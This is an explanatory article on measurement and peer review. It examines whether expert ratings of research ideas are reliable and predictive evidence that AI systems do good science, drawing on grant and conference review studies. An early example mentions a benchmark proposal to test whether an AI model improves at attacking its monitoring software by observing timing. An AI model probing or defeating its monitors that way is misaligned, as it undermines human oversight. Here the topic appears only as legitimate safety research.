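# How reliable is expert preference as evidence that AI systems produce better science?

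## What is an expert preference study, and what would make it good evidence?

In an expert preference study, qualified researchers judge which research ideas or papers are better by scoring them, ranking them or choosing between two. Most such studies are blinded, meaning the researchers do not know who or what wrote the work they are judging. Many claims that AI systems can do good science are based on these studies.

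Suppose an AI safety researcher opens a web form and finds two anonymous one-page proposals. One would test whether an AI model gets better at attacking the software that monitors it after observing how that software behaves, such as how long its checks take. The other would test whether programmers catch more planted bugs when an AI model reviews the code alongside them. An AI system wrote the first proposal and a doctoral student wrote the second. The researcher picks the first, and this counts as a win for the AI in the study.

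The student is made up, but the monitoring proposal is real. It is one of 135 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. *TASTE* used only AI-written proposals, while *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI ideas with human ones, and 79 reviewers scored both from 1 to 10. On *Ideation Arena* (2026), a platform for comparing the ideas of different AI systems, active researchers have made over 6,000 blind choices between pairs of ideas.

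Researchers rely on expert opinion because most ideas have no better test. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, as several programs did for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No such check exists for the monitoring proposal. Someone would have to run the experiment, which would take weeks or months, and people could still disagree afterwards about whether the answer mattered. Baig and colleagues add that much of AI safety research concerns risks from future systems, so there is no ground truth to check it against yet. An expert opinion is much quicker to get. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review, and a review took 32 minutes on average.

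### Three claims that a preference might support

People draw three quite different conclusions from results like these:

1. Experts like the idea.
2. The idea would succeed if someone tried it.
3. The system improves science.

The researcher's pick is direct evidence of liking, and of nothing else. To get from liking to success, one also has to know that experts can foresee how research turns out, and that is an empirical question. Impressions of an idea can come apart from its results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, describe a benchmark of seven machine-learning research competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the method worked. (They point out that this does not make the novelty ratings wrong. A new method can fail, and it is still new.)

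The claim that a system improves science needs still more evidence, because even a good idea may make no difference to a laboratory that already has plenty of ideas but is short of time. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports on a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the lab. The natural evidence for the claim is a trial that compares research done with and without the system, but even a trial can mislead if its outcome is a score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the ability under study. Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research into five levels of claim, from surface plausibility to scientific contribution,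 and treat the highest level as a direction for future work.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between the items rather than chance or the choice of rater. If a second panel of equally qualified people would have ranked the same proposals very differently, the scores have low reliability. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), in *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error.

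Validity is whether a score measures what people say it measures. It depends on how people interpret the score, so the same ratings can be valid evidence that experts like an idea but poor evidence that the idea would work. Using ratings to support the claim that an idea would work requires predictive validity, which is how well a score given before the work is done predicts how the work turns out.

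Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, note that scores must be reliable to be valid. If two experts' scores are unrelated, at least one expert's scores give no information about the ideas. Reliable scores can still be invalid, however. A panel that scored proposals by word count would be perfectly reliable without measuring the quality of the ideas.

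### Four ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest statistic. If two raters each choose one proposal from each of the same 100 pairs and make the same choice 61 times, they agree 61% of the time. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree about 50% of the time, so 61% is only about 11 points above chance.

Chance-corrected measures take this into account. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

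κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 61% agreement on choices between two gives (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.22. Real data look much like this. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, one pair of raters agreed on 61.2% of choices between two, for a kappa of 0.21. Another pair agreed on 49.1%, for a kappa of −0.02. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.6.

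The chance level depends on how often raters use each answer. Suppose two reviewers each call 20% of ideas promising. They would agree on 68% of ideas by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so 76% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.25. Kappa becomes useless when one rater always gives the same answer. This happened in *ragR* (2026), where kappa was 0 even though the two annotators disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements.

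Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to numerical scales, where a gap of four points should count for more than a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), pairs of people who rated scientific figures came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, and alpha was 0.51, meaning that they disagreed about half as much as random scores would have. Alpha needs enough overlap in what raters score, and Si and colleagues didn't use alpha because their reviewers had mostly read different ideas.

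The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the reliability of numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. If one reviewer gives three ideas 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9, their exact agreement is zero, but they order and space the ideas identically. An ICC that ignores each reviewer's general level is therefore 1. An ICC that also counts differences in level as disagreement is 0.67, because the variance between ideas is 4 and the variance between the reviewers' levels adds 2. Schmaling and Gallo use a conventional scale on which an ICC up to 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

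A statement that "experts agreed 58%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it reports. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images. For those labels, exact agreement was 0.576, a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.531, and Fleiss' kappa, which handles several raters but gives no partial credit, was 0.350.

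### What goes into a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the idea + rater's leniency + rater's own taste + shared bias linked to the source + noise

Quality is what the study is after. The other terms need some explaining.

- Leniency is how generously a rater scores everything. The four people who labelled those 168 images had average labels that ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.
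- A rater's own taste is how much more this rater likes this particular idea than other experts do. Someone who works on monitoring software may find the monitoring proposal unusually exciting, or unusually naive.
- Shared bias linked to the source is a push that most raters give, in the same direction, to ideas from one source. If AI systems write more fluently than doctoral students and experts mistake fluency for depth, every AI idea gains a little.
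- Noise is whatever would change if the same rater did the job again on another day.

Expert scores are noisier than one might expect. Schmaling and Gallo had 83 experienced grant reviewers score the same summaries of proposals twice, two weeks apart. Everyone in a group read the same summary, so their scores could differ only because of leniency, taste and noise. Of these, only noise does not persist from one occasion to the next. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which here estimates the share of variation between reviewers that persisted, averaged between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the summary. So roughly half to two thirds of the variation was noise, though three of the four groups had 30 people or fewer.

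Taste and quality are also hard to separate. When Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing their disagreements, 21% of the disagreements came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, which is close to pure taste. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in those cases one of the two researchers may simply have been right.

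Averaging over many independent raters reduces the effects of leniency, individual taste and noise, because these differ from rater to rater. It does not reduce a bias that the raters share, which shifts all their ratings in the same direction. Comparing each rater's ratings only with that rater's other ratings also controls for leniency, without needing many raters. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does this with 25,139 evaluations by 6,749 scientists, splitting each rating into the scientist's average and the deviation from it.

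A study can detect a difference between the average ratings of AI and human ideas even when its raters often disagree about which of two ideas is better. Suppose quality, leniency, taste and noise each have a variance of 1 on a ten-point scale. Quality is then a quarter of the variance of a single rating, for a reliability of 0.25, and two raters comparing two random ideas would agree only about 61% of the time (if all four terms follow a bell curve). With 100 AI ideas and 100 human ideas, three raters for each idea and nobody rating twice, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 points. If AI ideas really were 0.8 points better, that difference would be four standard errors, and the study would show it clearly. This is how Si and colleagues could find a statistically significant difference in average novelty alongside agreement of 56.1%, where chance gives 50%.

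Now suppose that AI ideas are no better than human ideas, but every expert gives them an extra half point for fluent prose. The same study would find a gap of 0.5 points, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. With 400 ideas on each side, the same gap would be five standard errors from zero. The larger sample reduces random error but leaves the half-point bias unchanged.

A comparison of averages can still be reliable when reviewers disagree about single ideas, but a shared bias will distort it if the bias is linked to the source of the ideas. If reviewers score all proposals too generously by the same amount, the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* makes this point about its own comparisons.

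Blinding removes any bias that comes from knowing the source, but not bias that comes from the text itself. Si and colleagues also had a language model rewrite all ideas, human and AI, in one style. In a small check, expert judges who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right 50% of the time. That is good evidence against a bias that depends on recognising AI work, but raters can still favour a trait that is more common in AI ideas without connecting it with AI.

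High agreement does not by itself show that a measure is valid. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that several indicators may agree because they share the same bias, and that their agreement supports validity only when there is an explanation of why they measure the intended thing.

### Three formulas

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average score from the reliability of one rater. For a panel of k raters, each with reliability r,

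panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 0.80. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored recordings of people speaking a second language, a far larger panel than any study of research ideas could recruit. A single rater's reliability for fluency was 0.371, and the formula gives 0.98 for the average of all 80.

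If the reliability of a single rater is unknown, a panel's reliability can still be estimated by comparing two halves of the panel. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, randomly splits each photograph's raters into two halves, correlates the halves' averages across photographs, and uses the formula to project the result to the full panel. Whether it starts from one rater's reliability or from the correlation between halves, the formula assumes that raters make independent errors. It cannot distinguish a shared bias from quality, so a panel whose members all overrate fluent prose will look more reliable because of that bias.

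The attenuation formula concerns the correlation between two imperfect measures, such as expert scores and later success. Noise in either one drags the correlation down:

observed correlation ≤ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the speaking data, a single rater with reliability 0.371 and a consensus with reliability 0.98 should correlate at no more than about 0.60. The average rater's correlation was 0.62, about as close to that limit as a sample estimate can be expected to get. For research ideas, if a panel's scores and the measure of success, perhaps citations, each have a reliability of 0.5, even experts with perfect foresight would show a correlation of only 0.5, and an observed 0.2 would correspond to a true 0.4. A weak correlation with success can therefore mean either that experts cannot foresee results or that their foresight was measured badly.

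The same reasoning explains why an AI judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives why this should be common. The judge is usually compared with the average of several people's scores, which contains less noise than any one person's score, whereas a comparison between two individuals includes the noise in both scores. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, an AI system came within one point of the average human score 93.4% of the time, while pairs of humans came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper cautions against reading such a gap as superhuman skill. Si and colleagues raise a further concern that a consistent AI judge may be "trading variance for bias".

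The last formula is for choices between two. Suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer, and two raters each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Baig and colleagues found that their researchers' first preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Solving for p gives 0.62, so on these assumptions a researcher is right on 62% of pairs even though agreement is only slightly above chance. This estimate is imprecise. With 370 comparisons, the 53% could easily be off by five points either way, and small changes in agreement near 50% change p a lot, from 0.50 at 50% agreement to 0.70 at 58%.

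After discussion and heavy filtering, held-out raters agreed with the reference answers on 77% of the pairs that made it into the benchmark, for which the formula gives a p of about 0.87. But the formula assumes equally accurate raters, and that assumption fails here. The reference answers came from researchers who had discussed the proposals, felt strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points. The held-out raters had played no part in those answers and could have any level of confidence. If the reference answers were always right, the held-out raters' accuracy would be 77%. If the reference answers were fallible but still more accurate than the held-out raters, the raters' accuracy would be between 77% and 87%.

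The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is rarely true. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people and an AI judge compared reconstructed scientific figures. They picked the same winner 46.7% of the time when the judge's scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when the scores were more than ten points apart. When difficulty varies like this, the formula overestimates accuracy. For example, if raters always get the same half of the pairs right and guess on the rest, they are right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%.

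Independence is the assumption that matters most for studies of AI. Two raters who always choose the longer proposal will agree on every pair, even when the shorter one is better. The equation also has a second solution. A p of 0.13 produces 77% agreement, as does a p of 0.87, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong.

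## How often do reviewers of grants and papers agree with one another?

Studies of peer review are the best guide to how much experts agree about research, because they cover far more ratings than any study of AI-generated ideas. In the largest datasets, one reviewer's score for a grant proposal has an intraclass correlation (ICC) of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which means that only about a quarter of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals.

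### Grant proposals

In an early experiment, *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent 150 proposals to new reviewers. The US National Science Foundation had already funded half of them and rejected the rest. If the new ratings had determined which half were funded, about a quarter of the decisions would have been different. Random selection would have changed half of the decisions, so kappa was about 0.5.

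Pier and colleagues (2018) found much less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess a group of 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were better, or on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. However, all 25 applications had won funding at the first or second attempt, and a set of uniformly good applications makes agreement look lower than it is, as explained below.

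Funders' archives cover the full range of proposals. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.26 for a single reviewer and 0.50 for the average of the 2.8 reviewers that a typical proposal had. Two reviewers of the same proposal typically differed by about 15 points, while the underlying differences between proposals had a standard deviation of only about 8 points. Single-reviewer reliability ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. The applicant's age and gender made no clear difference to reliability, and the size of the grant made very little.

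In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, the largest and most recent of these studies, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 of them in their main analysis. They published their predictions and methods before running it. They measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the same application, and this distance came to 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They then looked for anything that made the distance larger or smaller.

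| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Specialist reviewers instead of general panel members | 15% more |
| Humanities instead of mathematics and natural sciences | 13% more |
| Ten years later | 12% less |
| In-depth review instead of ordinary panel review | 6% less |
| Reviewers all of one gender instead of evenly split | 2% less |
| Grant sizes within the programme more varied, by one standard deviation | 2% less |
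| Reviewers' ages more varied, by one standard deviation | 1% more |
| More young reviewers, or a larger grant | No clear effect |

The largest of these effects is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and it is in the opposite direction to the one predicted by Hesselberg and colleagues, who had expected specialists to agree more. The results supported four of their 15 predictions and were the opposite of another four.

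Adjusting each score for how harsh or generous its reviewer generally was also reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. The remaining explanations are taste and noise, which a funder can't remove by correcting for strict reviewers.

At the four Norwegian funders, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29. Applications had 3.5 to 4.7 reviews on average, and averaging the scores raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability.

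### Papers

Reviewers agree only slightly more about finished papers than about grant proposals, even though they can see the results. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing in a meta-analysis and found a mean reliability of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) also reports these averages. If two reviewers each recommended half of all manuscripts for publication, a kappa of 0.17 would mean that they agreed on about 59% of the manuscripts. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find lower agreement, so 0.34 may be slightly too high.

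Editors and conference chairs combine several reviews and may discuss them, so agreement between two reviewers doesn't show how stable a decision is. The direct test is to run the whole process twice, as NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, did in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers at random into two committees and gave both the same sample of about a tenth of the submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Each paper had at least three reviewers in each committee, and its authors answered both sets of reviews.

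Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The second rejected 21 of the first's 43, and the first rejected 22 of the second's 44.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2023) reports almost the same outcome. The committees split on 23% of the papers, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The 23% slightly understates disagreement. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that authors withdrew 118 of the papers from both committees, and a withdrawn paper can't produce a split. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%.

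The committees could agree on three quarters of all papers and only half of the acceptances because most papers fail, which produces many shared rejections by chance. Two committees that accepted 23.5% of papers at random, roughly the usual rate at NeurIPS, would agree on 64% of decisions but share only 23.5% of their acceptances. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about a third in both experiments. (This is lower than in the 1981 grant experiment, although about a quarter of the decisions changed there too, because chance agreement was only 50% in that case.)

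Two committees tend to agree less on which papers to accept when they accept a smaller share of them. Suppose that the committees' scores correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve. They will share about 48% of their acceptances if each accepts a quarter of the papers, but only about 32% if each accepts a tenth, even though the reviewers are just as reliable. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* likewise suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

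Reviewers agree more readily on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer grant applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. Reviewers' numerical scores, however, were further apart for the poorer applications. Schmaling and Gallo also found that scores became more scattered when they added weaknesses to a proposal's summary. Two reviewers may both reject a proposal even though one scores it as fair and the other as deficient.

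No one seems to have run two full committees on the same papers since 2021. In October 2026, Huang called the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of this kind. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran a randomised experiment in 2026, but it compared a ban on language models with a rule allowing limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Such use could complicate future studies of agreement, because two reviewers who consult the same model are no longer independent.

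Huang estimated how often a second committee would have reached a different decision at ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews. From 2017 to 2025, estimated disagreement was 20–25% of decided papers, with no robust trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. Assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers, but the committees actually disagreed on 26.6%.

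That gap may come partly from discussion. ICLR reviewers see one another's reviews before their scores become final, and their scores tend to move closer together. Anyone who looks only at one committee's final scores will mistake some of this convergence for agreement about quality. Huang notes that randomness in the chairs' decisions could also explain the gap. The 2014 data show a similar gap. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores and found that, after correcting for leniency, half of the variation was particular to the reviewer. If a single reviewer's reliability were therefore 0.50, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29.

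### Higher agreement in the Marie Curie programme

Reviewers seem to agree more in the EU's Marie Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and mobility. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals that three reviewers each scored separately before meeting. For half of the proposals, the reviewers' scores were on average no more than 5.4 points from their mean, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ICC was 0.67, which Pina and colleagues describe as good agreement.

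The published spread of scores fits 0.67 much better as the reliability of the three reviewers' average than as that of one reviewer, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.26 from Austria. If single reviewers had been that reliable, average deviations of more than 10 points should have been rare, but about 16% of proposals had them. If 0.67 is the reliability of the average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.40 for one reviewer.

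The same formula makes the other studies' results comparable. For NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores serves as the reliability of the average.

| Source | Reviewers per item | Reliability of their average | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian proposals, Mutz and colleagues | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Norwegian proposals, Hesselberg and colleagues | 3.5–4.7 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.18–0.29 |
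| Marie Curie proposals, Pina and colleagues | 3 | 0.67 | about 0.40 |
| NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence | 3 or more | 0.55 | about 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021, Huang | about 4 | 0.59 | about 0.26 |

Marie Curie reviewers still agreed with one another more, though the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures. One possible reason they agreed more is that each reviewer's total for a proposal was a weighted average of scores on four or five separate criteria.

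### How a narrow range lowers the ICC

In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) raise a more general objection to the most pessimistic findings. If a study includes only good proposals, the differences between them are smaller relative to the noise, so the ICC falls even if the reviewers are just as accurate, an effect called range restriction. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), which describes software for demonstrating the effect, summarises their conclusion that studies of proposals from a narrow band of quality will often produce an ICC of zero, even when reliability over all proposals is adequate.

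A small example shows how this happens. Two reviewers score eight proposals from 1 to 10, and they always differ by exactly two points.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Two scores that differ by two points have a variance of 2, so the noise variance of a single score is 2. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance to 1. The averages of the eight proposals have a variance of 6, of which 1 is noise and 5 comes from real differences between proposals. The ICC is therefore 5 / (5 + 2), or 0.71.

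If we keep only the top four proposals, E to H, the reviewers still differ by two points on each one, and the averages have a variance of 1.67. Subtracting the same 1 for noise leaves 0.67, so the ICC is 0.67 / (0.67 + 2), or 0.25. With only the top three, the averages have a variance of 1, so subtracting the noise leaves 0 and the ICC is 0.

Something like this happened at two of the Norwegian funders. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam stayed closer together than those of any other funder, with an average distance of 0.54 points, and yet their ICC was the lowest of the four, at 0.18. At the Kavli Trust the average distance was 1.00 and the ICC was 0.26. Dam's scores simply covered a much narrower range, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against Kavli's 1.64. If Dam's reviewers had been just as noisy but had judged proposals that differed as much as Kavli's, their ICC would have been about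 0.55. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its own figures are less certain.)

The choice of measure also helps explain why the humanities had the highest reliability in Austria but the most disagreement in Norway. The Austrian study used the ICC, which rises with the variance between proposals, and that variance was more than twice as large in the humanities as in the natural sciences. The Norwegian study measured the distance between scores, which does not depend on how much the proposals differ.

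Range restriction probably explains a good deal of the ICC of zero that Pier and colleagues found. Schmaling and Gallo describe a review of seven earlier studies with ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50 for the combined scores of several reviewers. Several of those studies covered only a narrow range, such as the top 18% of applications, and a new analysis of the full range at two US organisations gave 0.61 and 0.64. But these values are about the same as those for the averages of several reviewers in Norway and at NeurIPS, and they are compatible with a single reviewer having a reliability of around 0.3. The Austrian and Norwegian archives also include rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Range restriction can reduce a low ICC to zero, but that doesn't mean the ICC would be high without it.

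Which ICC is relevant also depends on how a funder uses the scores. The ICC for all applications is relevant when weeding out hopeless ones, but if the funder has already done that and must choose among the best twenty, the relevant ICC is the one for those twenty. If it is near zero, the scores can't rank those applications, even if it would be unfair to judge the reviewers by that figure.

### Error or legitimate difference?

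Some people think reviewers disagree because judging research is hard and they make mistakes. Others think reviewers disagree because they know or care about different things, and that a good panel should include such differences. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that agreement is low mainly because grant assessment is many-sided, not because reviewers are incompetent.

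These readings can be tested by having the same person review the same proposal again. Expertise and values hardly change in two weeks, so a reviewer's scores should stay about the same if those are the source of disagreement, and change if the source is momentary mistakes. The retest by Schmaling and Gallo, described in the previous section, is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that roughly half to two thirds of the variation between reviewers was momentary. That may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers saw numbers with verbal labels the first time and only the labels the second time. They also scored short summaries, and people may have steadier opinions about a full proposal. Still, differences in values can't easily explain this much inconsistency.

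Persistence does not prove that a difference is legitimate, however. A reviewer can misunderstand a method in the same way every time.

In Norway, specialists agreed with one another less than generalists did. This offers some support for the other reading, because specialists should agree more if disagreement comes mostly from ignorance. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ. They add that funders may also send specialists the most complex applications, which would also lower their agreement.

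Asking reviewers to score each criterion separately could also help distinguish disagreements about a proposal's qualities from disagreements about how much each quality matters. Two reviewers who differ only in how they weigh the criteria should agree that a proposal is, say, original but risky, and disagree only about the overall score. Pina and colleagues had scores for each criterion, but found that they mostly followed reviewers' overall scores. If a general impression drives every criterion score, those scores can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

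A better test would have each reviewer judge many proposals whose features the researchers know or have deliberately varied. A reviewer who values tractability should consistently favour tractable proposals, whereas random error would show no such pattern. The Norwegian study could not test this because it recorded reviewers' gender, age and type but not their schools of thought or priorities. Recordings of reviewers explaining their disagreements, like those Baig and colleagues made for *TASTE*, can also help separate disputes about facts from disputes about importance.

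If disagreement often marks bold ideas that only some experts appreciate, then proposals that divided their reviewers should include more big successes. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no association between disagreement and citations among 227 funded biomedical applications. But the study covered only the 11% of applications that won funding, which would seldom have included proposals that badly divided their reviewers.

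The two readings also have different implications for larger panels. If reviewers disagree because they make independent mistakes, averaging more of their scores reduces the effect of those mistakes. But if they disagree because they have different values, the average reflects that panel's mix of values, and an equally qualified panel with a different mix could reliably prefer a different proposal. Choosing reviewers who think alike would raise agreement without making the decisions more correct. Cortes and Lawrence see some benefit in inconsistent mistakes, because if every committee made the same mistake, they would all reject the same kind of paper every time.

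## Do reviewers' scores predict which research succeeds?

Research that reviewers rate highly tends to do only slightly better afterwards. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies of grant review. *Registered report protocol* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2025), the published plan for the Norwegian study, quotes their conclusion that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

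### The dispute over NIH grants

The largest test covers more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives applications a percentile score, where a 5 means that only about 5% of the applications to the same panel did as well or better. Li and Agha (2015) counted the publications that acknowledged each grant, the citations those publications received, and the patents that followed from them.

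Grants with better scores tended to have more publications, citations and patents. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 19.6% fewer citations and 8.8% fewer publications. Eminent scientists may get both good scores and many citations, which could explain part of these differences. When Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, differences of 15.2% and 7.4% remained, and controls for career stage, earlier grants and institution hardly changed them. With all these controls, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

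Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. They also split the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. In a random pair with one grant from each half, the more-cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

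Both results can hold, because a real difference between averages can be much smaller than the variation between individual grants. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so grants with a score of 5 would get about 96 more citations on average than grants with a score of 15. But citation counts for grants with the same score had a standard deviation of about 600. An average difference of 96 is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it is very little help to a panel choosing between two of them.

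People have suggested other explanations for the conflict. Clancy, in *What does peer review know*, suspects that it arose because Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants can dominate, and prefers a logarithmic scale. Using raw counts might explain the 1%, but not the 54%, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median. Fang and colleagues suspected that Li and Agha's result came partly from grants with very poor scores, and from the growth in citations over the decades in which the NIH became more selective. However, Li and Agha compared grants within the same year, and the research blog Nintil points out that their charts still show the relationship among the better-scored grants. Fang and colleagues also found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

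The 2009 economic stimulus provided another test because it gave the NIH money for projects it would normally have turned down. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these with projects funded in the usual way. According to Clancy, a normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited 5% of papers, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. At the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, however, 165 stimulus grants had about as many citations per dollar as 458 ordinary ones. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, notes that this doesn't show the two groups were equally good. With so few grants, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

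### What happens to papers

Manuscripts allow a fuller test, because authors usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected ones appeared elsewhere. Clancy reports that, in the subset with at least two reviewers' scores, better scores correlated weakly with more citations among 89 rejected papers. Among 40 accepted papers, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from noise.

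The study is better known for showing that the journals had rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited. But the journals took only about 8% of the papers that were eventually published anywhere, so a random choice would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The three journals did publish the fifteenth most cited paper, and one out of fifteen is about what a random choice would have included. Editors had also turned down 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers, so the finding is mostly about editors' decisions rather than reviewers' scores.

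In larger samples, journals do recognise better work on average. Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals. Papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the most cited, and even rejected papers were cited more if their reviews were better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts got about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

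Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the submitted papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

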